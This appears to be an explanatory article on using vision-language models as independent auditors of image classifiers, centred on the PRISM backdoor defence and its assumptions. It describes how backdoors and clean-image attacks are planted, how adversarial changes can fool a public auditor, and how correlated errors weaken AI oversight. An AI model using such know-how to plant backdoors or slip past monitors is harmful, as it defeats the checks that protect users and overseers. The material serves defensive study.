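# Trusting an external auditor model: how vision-language models that check inputs can be misled

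## What an auditor model is and what it is asked to catch

An auditor model is a separate AI model that checks an input, or another model's answer to that input, before the surrounding system acts. The model it checks is the audited model, which security papers usually call the victim model. The audited model is often an image classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed list. The auditor is then typically a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together and can match pictures with words. Suppose a company builds a driving system around a traffic-sign classifier that it downloaded from a public repository. The company can test the classifier but has no record of who trained it or on what data. If a general-purpose vision-language model also labels every sign, the system can refuse to act when the two labels differ.

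The second opinion helps only when the auditor is right and the audited model is wrong. How often that happens depends on how a vision-language model maps an image to a name.

### From a picture to a name

Much of this research uses CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, as the auditor. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in a space of many dimensions. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so they can be compared. Training moves the embeddings of a picture and its caption towards the same direction and moves those of mismatched pairs apart. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, describes the training task as picking, from 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets, the one that really accompanied a given image. The model was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet,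 so nobody had to label pictures by hand.

The trained model can also classify images using a list of classes that was not used in training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder embeds the sentences. The model then assigns the image the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the image's embedding, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

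OpenAI's own example is sorting dogs from cats. If a photo has a cosine of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.21 with "a photo of a cat" (invented numbers), the answer is "dog". To add parrots, the user writes one more sentence. The rule picks the best match on the list, however poor, so a photo of a rabbit would still be labeled a dog or a cat.

In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) report 77.0% accuracy for the original CLIP on ImageNet, the standard test set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 85.0% for its 2025 successor, SigLIP 2. Accuracy depends on how the sentences are worded. SigLIP 2 reached that score by averaging seven phrasings, but dropped to 80.0% with the single phrasing "a … in a video game". Some tasks are hard for this kind of model. OpenAI found the original CLIP little better than random guessing at counting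 objects, and weak at telling apart car models or species of flower.

A generative vision-language model does the same job by taking an image and a question and writing its answer as text. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that gave the model no list of classes, four options, or all 1,000 class names. Four options make the task look easier than it is. Accuracy was 10–15% lower with wrong options that a classifier often confuses with the right one than with random ones. With the full list, models sometimes answered with a name that was not on it, and the researchers matched that answer to the class name with the nearest embedding.

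Generative models have a poor reputation for image classification, which is partly undeserved. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) found ten of them far behind CLIP, although some of the ten use CLIP as their image encoder. Kisel and colleagues traced much of the gap in such comparisons to wrong labels in ImageNet and poor matching of the models' free-text answers to class names. On corrected labels for 625 of the classes, GPT-4o reached 82.4%, against 87.1% for SigLIP 2 and 90.0% for EVA-02, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models may well have closed the gap.

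An auditor usually needs a score for every class, not just one answer in words. In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to classify the image, then score each class by the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the first token (word fragment) of the class name. This takes little compute, but two class names that begin with the same token necessarily get the same score.

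### Backdoors and adversarial perturbations

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally unless the input contains a particular pattern or feature, called the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose, called the target class. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built the first one in *BadNets* (2017). Their traffic-sign classifier read a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, and lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs.

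The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes a backdoor attack in which the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to the target class, so that the classifier learns to associate the patch with that label. A buyer who tests the model on his own images won't find the backdoor, since none of them carries the patch. Retraining may not remove it either. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored network from American traffic signs to Swedish ones, it still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

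An adversarial perturbation needs no access to training. The attacker takes a finished model and an image it classifies correctly, and computes a small change to the pixels that makes the answer wrong. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, write this as an optimisation problem. The quantity to push down is

score of the true class − highest score of any other class,

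and the constraint is that the changed image stays within a distance ε of the original. Once the difference falls below zero, a wrong class has overtaken the right one. A common limit is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value of each pixel move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People generally cannot see such a change.

Gu and colleagues called adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". An adversarial perturbation exploits a weakness that nobody intended, whereas someone who can influence training plants a backdoor deliberately. The backdoor attacker therefore needs access to both the training process and the later input, but can choose almost any trigger and reuse it on any image.

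A yellow square triggers the label "speed limit" only in a network that has learned the association, so an auditor that hasn't learned it should not react to the square. But a perturbation computed on one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer, so the auditor may share the weakness that the attacker is exploiting.

Two numbers describe how well a system holds up against backdoors. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of unattacked inputs that the system answers correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs from other classes that the system assigns to the target class. Inputs already in the target class are excluded because, if the target is "speed limit", giving that label to a real speed-limit sign is correct. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class. If the target class is "airplane", the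 attacker gets 9,000 attempts, and an ASR of 1% means that 90 of them worked. When the system includes an auditor, both numbers describe the final output of the whole system. Both are needed because a system that refused every input would have an ASR of zero but also a CA of zero.

### Consistency auditors and guard models

A consistency auditor checks whether the audited model's answer fits what the image shows. It receives the image, the list of class names and the audited model's answer, and returns a verdict on that answer. Multi-Shield, the defence that Villani and colleagues propose, is about as plain an example as one could build. CLIP scores the image against every class name, and the system computes

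highest similarity of any class − similarity of the class the audited model chose.

If the two models agree, the result is zero and the system returns the answer. If the result is above zero, the system abstains. With the earlier invented numbers, an audited model that labeled the dog a cat would produce 0.28 − 0.21 = 0.07, so the user would get no answer.

Multi-Shield worked well against an attack on the classifier alone. The attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to zero, and with Multi-Shield in place the system abstained on 91.8% of the attacked images. However, a mistake by CLIP can now make the system abstain when the classifier is right. Accuracy on clean images fell to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and, on the harder ImageNet, from 70.9% to 63.8% for one classifier. PRISM, the defence of Xu and colleagues, sets a more lenient threshold and gives the auditor's own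 answer where Multi-Shield would abstain.

A guard model labels content safe or unsafe under a written policy. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model an "independent safety auditor" and defines it as a function that takes an image and a text prompt and returns a verdict, plus a risk category if the verdict is "unsafe". If the request is safe, it goes to the main model; otherwise, the user gets it back with an error message. Some guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024), are trained to check the main model's reply as well. The format has since spread beyond images, and the basic guard prompt in *Omni-UBench* (2026) is written to get the same verdict and category for text, images, audio and video.

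The correct verdict depends on the policy, which can change. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, presents a guard model that reads its rules with each request and identifies the rule that the content breaks. The same picture can be safe under one operator's rules and unsafe under another's, and a real danger may correctly be labelled "safe" if no active rule covers it. Following changing rules is still difficult. SingGuard got 74% of such cases right, compared with 65% for a general model of similar design.

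Each kind of auditor would miss cases the other is meant to catch. A guard model would not flag a stop sign that a classifier labels as a speed limit sign, because the error breaks no content policy. A consistency auditor would pass a photo of a weapon labeled "weapon", because the label matches the image.

### Why defenders went outside the suspect model

Examining the suspect model itself is a more direct way to find a backdoor than asking a second model. Defenders without clean training data have tried this in two ways. One is to inspect the weights, as in Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, which looks for internal channels that are unusually sensitive to changes in the input and removes them. The other is to alter the input. SCALE-UP rescales the pixel values and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, on the theory that the model responds differently to triggered images than to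 ordinary ones.

Both ideas rely on the backdoor leaving a particular trace, and an attacker can choose a backdoor that does not leave it. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Xu and colleagues, pruning cut the ASR of the original BadNets patch from 88% to 12%, but left a trigger blended faintly over the whole image at 76%. SCALE-UP cut the patch's ASR to 0.2% but did almost nothing against the blended trigger (97.5%) or a slight warping of the image (89%). The older defences did worst against GCB, a "clean-image" backdoor whose trigger is a natural feature of the picture. Seven of the eight left its ASR at 100%, and the eighth left it at 69%. Xu and colleagues were proposing a rival defence, but they ran the older methods with published settings.

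Inspection may still work despite these problems. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) points out that every backdoor changes the model's weights somehow, and that triggers invisible to the eye still tend to produce separable patterns inside the network. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measured traces in the image, the internal features and the weights, and found that an attack that leaves small traces in one place often leaves larger ones elsewhere. But defenders don't know where to look, and attackers are getting better. The backdoor in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) kept a high success rate against every defence and detection method tested.

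An outside model such as CLIP avoids this search because it is unaffected by how the attacker hid the backdoor in another network. When Xu and colleagues used CLIP alone to classify the attacked CIFAR-10 images, the ASR stayed below 1% for all eleven backdoors they tested. But replacing the suspect classifier with CLIP would reduce accuracy on clean images, since CLIP was right on only 86.7% of them, against an average of 92.0% for the classifiers. Averaging the two models' scores raised clean accuracy to 94.7% but left the ASR at 76%, presumably because a backdoored classifier is so confident when its trigger is present that its score outweighs CLIP's. The remaining option is to have the classifier answer and allow the auditor to overrule it.

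How safe it is to rely on an auditor depends on what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker has little or none and can at most send queries and read the replies. Many real cases fall in between. When an auditor checks the inputs to a classifier, an attacker may know more about one of these models than the other. For example, a company may keep its classifier secret but use a public model such as CLIP as the auditor. An attacker who can only query the classifier could then download all of the auditor's weights.

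## How a semantic auditor decides

A system that lets an auditor overrule a classifier needs a rule for when to do so. Overruling at every disagreement would replace many correct answers with the auditor's mistakes, while overruling only in extreme cases would let triggered images through. PRISM (Prototype Refinement and Inspection via Statistical Monitoring) bases its rule on the images it has already accepted. Xu and colleagues call the method semantic auditing because it checks an answer against what the picture shows, without examining how the classifier reached it.

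PRISM sends each image to both models and uses the auditor's scores to measure how well the image supports the audited model's answer. If the support exceeds a threshold, PRISM keeps that answer. Otherwise, it returns the auditor's answer. Each accepted image then helps set the standard for later ones.

### Two passes and two kinds of score

The two models run in parallel, and PRISM uses only the class the audited model chose, so a triggered classifier's high confidence doesn't affect the verdict. The classifier's design also matters little. Xu and colleagues usually audited PreActResNet18, a small image-recognition network, but when they tried three other networks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR stayed below 2% for every type of attack tested.

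The usual auditor is an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. PRISM leaves the auditor's weights unchanged. For each class on the list, the auditor computes two cosine similarities. The first compares the image's embedding with the text anchor, the embedding of a sentence such as "a photo of a frog". This is ordinary zero-shot classification, and the text anchors never change. The second compares the image's embedding with the prototype, the running average of the image embeddings that PRISM has accepted for that class.

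The prototype adapts the auditor to the dataset it is checking. A text anchor reflects what people across the internet caption as a frog. But CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and a frog at that size may not look like most captioned photos of frogs. A prototype built from accepted CIFAR-10 frogs accounts for this difference.

PRISM fuses the two scores into one:

score = λ × text score + (1 − λ) × prototype score,

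where λ is 0.5 by default. If an image has a text score of 0.24 and a prototype score of 0.36 for some class (invented numbers), its fused score is 0.30. Xu and colleagues give this formula twice and swap the weight, so that λ multiplies the text score in one version and the prototype score in the other. This is harmless at 0.5, but at 0.7 the same image would score 0.276 under one version and 0.324 under the other. The *PRISM* code page lists the weight as "alpha" and doesn't specify which score it multiplies, so anyone who wants to change the default should check the code itself.

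A generative model's text score is a log-probability, which is on a different scale from a cosine, so PRISM rescales it using the lowest and highest values in the current batch of images. An image's score therefore depends slightly on the other images in its batch. For the prototypes, PRISM takes image embeddings from the part of the generative model that processes images. If the list of classes is long, CLIP first picks the 100 most likely ones and the generative model chooses among those. A defender who replaces CLIP with a larger model may still depend on CLIP for the shortlist.

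### The margin and the threshold

The logit margin, written Δ, expresses how strongly the auditor supports the audited model's answer:

Δ = exp(score of the audited model's answer − highest score of any other class).

If the auditor also ranks that answer first, the difference is positive and Δ is above 1; if it ranks another class first, Δ is below 1. Multi-Shield abstains at any disagreement, so in effect it uses a fixed threshold of 1. The exponential function doesn't change which of two margins is larger, and for differences as small as CLIP's it does little more than add 1, since exp(0.08) is 1.083.

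A fixed threshold treats all classes alike, although an auditor may find some much harder than others. It might separate frogs from everything else by a wide margin but trucks from cars only narrowly. PRISM therefore keeps a separate record for each class and computes a threshold τ from it:

τ = μ + [ζ + (γ/6)(ζ² − 1)] σ.

Here μ is the mean of the earlier margins for that class, σ is their standard deviation, and γ is their skewness, a measure of how lopsided they are. The defender sets ζ, which controls how strict the test is, and the default is −2. PRISM accepts the audited model's answer if Δ is greater than τ. (The code page calls ζ "gamma", which is confusing because the paper uses that letter for skewness.)

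Without the skewness term, the threshold would be two standard deviations below the mean. If margins followed a normal distribution, PRISM would then reject about 2.3% of clean images, or one in 44. But margins do not follow a normal distribution. When skewness is positive, the long tail is on the right and the left side is short, so the cutoff for the lowest 2.3% of values is less than two standard deviations below the mean. The skewness term corrects for this. It comes from the Cornish-Fisher expansion, a formula from the 1930s that estimates the percentiles of a lopsided distribution.

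With ζ = −2, the bracket simplifies to −2 + γ/2. Positive skew therefore raises the threshold τ, and PRISM rejects more inputs than it would without the correction. Xu and colleagues at one point imply that positive skew leads to fewer rejections, but they correctly explain in their appendix that negative skew lowers the threshold, so PRISM rejects fewer valid images.

The correction is suitable only for mild skew. At γ = 4, τ equals the mean, and PRISM would reject a large share of clean images. Xu and colleagues cap the skewness estimate at ±10 to keep the threshold from moving too far, but this cap is loose. At +10, τ is three standard deviations above the mean and almost no images pass, while at −10 it is seven below and almost all do. A second safeguard, which is probably more useful, phases the correction in over roughly the first 100 images, because skewness estimates from a few images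 are unreliable.

### A worked example

Suppose that the margins PRISM has accepted for "airplane" have a mean of 1.06, a standard deviation of 0.04 and a skewness of 0.6. All the numbers in this example are invented. The threshold is

τ = 1.06 + [−2 + 0.1 × 3] × 0.04 = 1.06 − 0.068 = 0.992.

With no skew it would have been 0.980, and with a skewness of −0.6 it would have been 0.968.

The audited model receives a clean photo of an airplane and labels it "airplane". The auditor's fused score is 0.30 for "airplane" and 0.22 for the next best class, "bird". The margin is exp(0.08) = 1.083, which is above 0.992, so the auditor accepts the label.

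The next image is a frog with a backdoor trigger, and the audited model again labels it "airplane". The auditor, which has never learned the trigger, scores "airplane" at 0.18 and "frog" at 0.30. The margin is exp(0.18 − 0.30) = 0.887, so PRISM rejects the label and returns "frog".

A third image shows an airplane from an odd angle. The audited model classifies it correctly, but the auditor gives "airplane" 0.250 and "bird" 0.255. Multi-Shield would abstain here. PRISM accepts the answer because the margin, exp(−0.005) = 0.995, is above the threshold of 0.992. That threshold allows the audited model's answer to score up to 0.008 below the auditor's top class. This tolerance protects correct answers from small errors by the auditor, but it also helps an attacker, who only needs to bring the target class within 0.008 of the top score.

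The threshold can also be above 1, in which case an answer may fail the test even though the auditor ranks the same class first. The system then returns the auditor's answer, which is the same label, so the user sees no difference.

### Learning from accepted images

PRISM updates its records only with images that pass the test. It has no correct labels to learn from, so it files each accepted image under the class the audited model gave. If N images have shaped a prototype so far, the new prototype is

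(N × old prototype + sum of the new embeddings) / (N + number of new images),

rescaled to length 1. Every image counts equally, so the thousandth image moves the average by only about a thousandth of its distance from it. For the margins, PRISM stores the number of images in each class and the running sums of Δ, Δ² and Δ³, which are enough to calculate the mean, standard deviation and skewness. It does not have to keep any images, and the work per image stays the same however long the system runs.

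This selection is meant to keep triggered images out of the records. Leaving out the lowest margins also raises the mean, reduces the standard deviation and makes the skewness more positive, and all three changes raise τ. PRISM should therefore reject more clean images than the 2.3% that the theory suggests. This may partly explain why, on CIFAR-10, it rejected 5.8% of the clean images that the audited model had classified correctly. Under GCB, the backdoor whose trigger is a natural feature, it rejected 19.6% of such images. Rejecting a clean image does no harm if the auditor also labels it correctly. PRISM rejected 99.5% of the triggered images that had fooled the audited model.

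### Results

Xu and colleagues tested PRISM against 11 backdoor attacks on 17 datasets and compared it with eight other defences. The attacks fall into four groups:

- classic attacks, which add the same patch or overlay to every image;
- dynamic attacks, which adapt the trigger to each image;
- clean-label attacks, which add the trigger only to training images that already belong to the target class, so that every label remains correct;
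- clean-image attacks, which change training labels and leave the pictures alone.

The experiments covered 91 of the 187 possible combinations of attack and dataset. All 11 attacks ran on five datasets, and only three of them ran on the other twelve.

On CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 96.4% without a defence and 0.8% with PRISM. REFINE, the best of the eight rival defences, reduced it to 14.3%. PRISM also raised clean accuracy from 92.0% to 93.2%, even though CLIP alone is less accurate than the classifiers it was checking. This gain is possible because CLIP and the classifiers make different mistakes. When a classifier mislabels a clean image, CLIP often gives that label little support, so PRISM replaces some ordinary wrong labels as well as those caused by the attack. Clean accuracy rose under ten of the eleven attacks and fell by one point under the other.

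The advertised ASR of "under 1%" is an average over 11 attacks. Seven had an ASR of zero, two had 1.1%, one had 2.2%, and GCB had 4.4%. These are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that each comes from about 90 attacked images, although the full test set would supply 9,000. If so, GCB succeeded on four images, and its true ASR could be from about 1% to 11%. An attack with no successes in 90 attempts could still have a true rate of 3%. The average is more reliable because it pools all the attacks. Eight successes in 990 attempts would put it between about 0.4% and 1.6%, still far below any rival's.

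Results on the other datasets were similar or somewhat worse. On the four others tested with all 11 attacks, the average ASR ranged from 0.3% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) to 4.4% on MNIST (handwritten digits). The share of training data the attacker had tampered with made little difference. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 0.7% with 1% of the data tampered with and 1.1% with 10%.

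The two simpler uses of CLIP described earlier help explain PRISM's performance. On CIFAR-10, CLIP alone had an ASR of 0.4%, even lower than PRISM's, so the protection comes from the auditor's independence, and the threshold does not add to it. The threshold improves accuracy, above all where CLIP is weak. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, CLIP alone classified only 25.1% of clean images correctly, while PRISM reached 93.4%. Averaging the two models' scores left an ASR on CIFAR-10 of between 18% and 100%, depending on the attack.

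PRISM with CLIP took 12.5 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip when images arrived one at a time, making it between second and fourth fastest of the nine defences. Larger generative auditors are slower, and Xu and colleagues consider CLIP good enough for most uses. They also adapted PRISM to an image-captioning model by checking whether the caption's embedding matches the image's. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero, with little loss of caption quality.

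### Comparison with defences that rely on the suspect model

The eight rival defences repair the suspect model, watch how it reacts to altered inputs, or change the inputs before it sees them.

Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), introduced in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022), assumes that a backdoor makes parts of the network unusually sensitive. Each layer of an image classifier contains many channels, which respond to different patterns in the image. CLP uses the network's weights to calculate an upper limit on how strongly each channel can react to a change in the input, then removes every channel whose limit is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the average for its layer. In a network with the BadNets backdoor, the channels that reacted most to the trigger tended to have high limits.

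CLP and PRISM both look for outliers using a mean and a standard deviation, but CLP calculates them from weights that the attacker has influenced. In tests by Xu and colleagues, CLP reduced the ASR of four attacks to below 5% but left SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to the image, at 93.5%. CLP removes outlier channels, so it misses a backdoor spread over many ordinary ones.

SCALE-UP needs only the suspect model's answers. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply all the pixel values of an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, with a cap at the maximum brightness, and calculate

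consistency = number of brightened copies that keep the original label / number of copies.

Brightening a clean image soon makes it unrecognisable and changes its label, whereas a triggered image tends to keep the target label. SCALE-UP flags an image if its label consistency is above a threshold. Guo and colleagues prove that triggered images keep their label, but the proof assumes that the training set contains almost as many poisoned images as clean ones, or that the network has overfitted to the poisoned ones. A real attacker would usually poison far fewer images. Clean images of some classes also keep their label, which causes false alarms. On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP reduced average clean accuracy to 83.7%.

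*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tries to destroy the trigger before it reaches the suspect model. In earlier defences of this kind, a mild change to the image may leave the trigger working, but a strong one also destroys the features that the classifier needs. Chen, Shao and colleagues argue that this conflict arises because the classifier's outputs must keep their old meaning. REFINE therefore reassigns the outputs, so that "truck" might now stand for "frog". It also trains a second network to redraw each image to match, so the classifier should call a redrawn frog a truck. This allows much stronger changes to the image. The defender needs a set of unlabeled images similar to the original training data, whereas PRISM can start with the images that users send.

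The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over the 11 attacks. The five rivals it omits had average ASRs between 28.8% and 55.3%.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR for one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 96.4% | 100% |
| CLP | 90.1% | 34.6% | 100% |
| SCALE-UP | 83.7% | 37.5% | 100% |
| REFINE | 86.9% | 14.3% | 100% |
| CLIP alone | 86.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Average of both models' scores | 94.7% | 75.7% | 100% |
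| PRISM | 93.2% | 0.8% | 4.4% |

The 100% in the rows for CLP, SCALE-UP and REFINE comes from the GCB attack. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack, in which a dishonest annotator mislabels a small share of the training images that all have a natural feature in common, such as a certain background colour. The classifier learns to associate this feature with the target class. At test time, the attacker uses an image generator to add the feature to other pictures.

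The GCB paper tests the attack against nine defences, including CLP. Most of the others need access to the training data. GCB's average attack success rate remained at 87.0%, compared with 11.0% for BadNets, and only one defence brought GCB's rate below 70%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the training trigger, which occurs naturally, and the test-time trigger, which the generator adds. Many defences assume that poisoned and clean images form separate groups inside the network, but GCB does not separate them so clearly.

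REFINE probably fails against GCB for a more specific reason. Its training images have no labels, so the redrawing network has to learn from the suspect model's predictions. Those predictions are mostly right if the trigger is a patch, because no clean image contains the patch. But some clean images contain GCB's natural feature, and the suspect model may assign them to the target class, in which case REFINE would learn the backdoor along with the task. CLIP wasn't trained on the annotator's labels, and on its own it assigned only 0.4% of GCB's images to the target class.

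PRISM's lead over REFINE depends heavily on the two clean-image attacks, GCB and FLIP, and the research group that developed PRISM also developed GCB. Without GCB, REFINE's average ASR on CIFAR-10 would be 5.7%. Without either attack, it would be 3.0%, against 0.4% for PRISM. On the traffic signs of GTSRB, REFINE did better against the other nine attacks, with an average ASR of 0.3% and a clean accuracy of 98.1%, compared with 3.1% and 93.7% for PRISM. A defender who trusts the people who labeled the data and has suitable unlabeled images would do better with REFINE on that task. But many buyers of a finished model cannot know who labeled its training data, and PRISM is the safer choice for them because none of the 11 attacks defeated it on either dataset.

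Xu and colleagues also compared PRISM with nine defences that require the full training data. Eight had average ASRs between 20% and 46% on CIFAR-10. The ninth, an earlier method from the same group called CGD, did slightly better than PRISM, with an ASR of 0.2% and the same clean accuracy. CGD also uses a trusted vision-language model, in its case to separate poisoned training images from clean ones. The two most successful defences therefore both rely on a model that the attacker did not influence, and both would be at risk if that model were wrong or compromised.

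## What a defender assumes when trusting the auditor

PRISM's protection comes from its auditor, so a defender who installs it relies on several assumptions about that auditor. Xu and colleagues assume that it is "public, pre-trained, and clean". They also describe its feature space as "statistically independent" of the poisoned data behind the audited model, because the auditor learned from an enormous, general collection of images and text. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the others hold.

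### Five assumptions

1. The auditor's weights are clean. A trigger that makes the auditor give an attacker's chosen answer would disprove this. High accuracy on ordinary images doesn't confirm it, because a backdoored model has that too. PRISM keeps the auditor's weights frozen, which rules out tampering while the system runs but not tampering before the defender downloaded them.

2. The auditor's errors are independent of the audited model's. This is false if the auditor errs more often on the images that the audited model gets wrong than on the rest.

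3. The auditor knows the domain. Low accuracy alone does not disprove this. CLIP misnames most of the traffic signs in GTSRB, yet PRISM's average ASR there was 3.6%. To catch an attack, the auditor only has to find the target class less plausible than some other class, so the assumption fails when it cannot tell the target class from the true one. The ASR does hide a cost, however. After rejecting a label, PRISM returns the auditor's own, which may be wrong without being the one the attacker wanted.

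4. The auditor judges by what the picture shows. This is false if its verdict stays the same when someone removes or blurs the object, or changes because of something irrelevant, such as a word printed in the corner.

5. The attack leaves the true meaning visible. If an attacker pastes a large dog over a photo of a cat, "dog" is a reasonable answer, and an auditor that accepts it has made no mistake. One could test this by showing the attacked images to people. The assumption fails if they choose the target class or cannot agree.

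The last assumption is that the attacker won't use triggers that add features of the target class, such as parts of a dog when the target class is "dog". An attacker has no reason to avoid such triggers, but Xu and colleagues left them out when they tested attacks aimed at the auditor. They argue that an image with these features really does belong to the target class, so the attack no longer counts as a backdoor. This is a fair definition, but the owner of a driving system would still want to know about a stop sign that someone has half turned into a speed-limit sign.

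### Separate weights and joint failure

The auditor and the audited model come from different sources and have separate weights, so damage to one does not affect the other. But this does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Two networks trained separately on photos of cows on grass may both misname a cow on a beach.

A backdoor attack gets past the auditor when the audited model gives the target class and the auditor accepts it. The share of attacked images on which this happens is

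share that fool the audited model × share of those that the auditor accepts.

If an attack fools the audited model 95% of the time and the auditor accepts 1% of those cases, the attack succeeds 0.95% of the time (0.95 × 0.01). If the auditor accepts 60% of them, the attack succeeds 57% of the time. The difference comes entirely from the auditor's acceptance rate. A defender cannot infer this rate from the auditor's accuracy on ordinary images, because it covers only attacked images that have already fooled the audited model.

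The effect of shared errors depends on how often each model fails. Suppose an attack fools the audited model on 95% of images, and the auditor would accept the target class on 1% of all attacked images. Both models fail on 0.95% of the images if their errors are independent, and on 1% if the audited model also fails on every image where the auditor fails. Overlap matters much more for ordinary mistakes on clean images. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of clean images are both wrong on 1% of them if their errors are independent, and on 10% if their errors overlap completely.

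Against a strong backdoor, the auditor's few natural mistakes do little harm, whichever inputs they affect. The danger is an attack that raises the auditor's error rate from 1% to 60%. An attacker could do this with a pixel change computed on CLIP that also works on the audited model, or through collusion, in which both models carry the same backdoor. There is good support for the narrow independence claim, that the auditor does not react to a trigger it never learned. CLIP alone resisted all eleven backdoors on CIFAR-10, although none of those attackers was trying to fool CLIP.

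### When only the auditor is fooled

PRISM can also fail when the audited model is healthy and gives the right answer. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a stop sign, but an attacker has altered the image so that the auditor scores "stop" at 0.25 and "speed limit" at 0.27 (invented numbers). The margin for "stop" is exp(−0.02) = 0.980. If the threshold for that class is 0.992, PRISM rejects the correct answer and returns "speed limit", an error the system would not have made without the auditor.

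PRISM's rule implies that if an attack makes the auditor reject the right answer and prefer the target class on 60% of images, its attack success rate would be 60%, even if the classifier ignored the attack. This is an inference from the rule, not a measured result. The attacker doesn't need to have influenced anyone's training or to know anything about the classifier. He needs only the auditor, and if that is a public version of CLIP, he can practise on his own copy.

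Lowering the threshold helps an attacker who has planted a backdoor, while raising it helps an attacker who can fool the auditor, so adjusting the threshold cannot block both attackers.

A system can also refuse to answer when the auditor rejects a label, as Multi-Shield does. The table compares the two rules, assuming for simplicity that the auditor accepts a label only if it ranks the same class first, and that a model is right unless the attack fools it.

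| Models fooled by the attack | Auditor's answer replaces a rejected one | System refuses to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Right answer | Right answer |
| Audited model only | Right answer | No answer |
| Auditor only | Wrong answer | No answer |
| Both, towards the same class | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| Both, towards different classes | Wrong answer | No answer |

If the system refuses to answer when the two models disagree, a wrong answer gets out only if both make the same mistake. But refusals interrupt service, and an attacker who only wants to stop the system can trigger them deliberately, which is also a problem for guard models. Refusal is probably the better rule where a person or a safe default can take over, as when a doctor reads the scan instead. A car approaching a junction has to do something, so if the system refuses, something else must decide what the car does.

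### Do models make the same mistakes?

Both rules work better when the two models make different mistakes. Two good models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so a measure of whether they make the same mistakes has to allow for chance agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced such a measure, called error consistency. It takes the fraction of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the fraction expected from independent models with the same accuracies, and divides by the largest value that difference could have.

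Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refine this into a score they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, whereas CAPA treats them as disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so that 51% against 49% doesn't count as a firm choice. The observed agreement on a question is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The score is then

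CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions, and always assign 100% probability to their answer, would both be right on 81% of questions if they were independent. They would both be wrong on 1%, and on a third of those they would choose the same wrong option by chance, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88%, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

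Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 language models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Goel and colleagues also had nine language models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for the models' real accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family marked a small Qwen2.5 model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions, by 51% to 41%. An auditor that shares the audited model's mistakes would approve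 them too. Goel and colleagues note that they found a correlation but did not establish a cause, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it worse.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is simpler and closer to what an auditor's owner needs to know. Among 71 models on Helm, Stanford's public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

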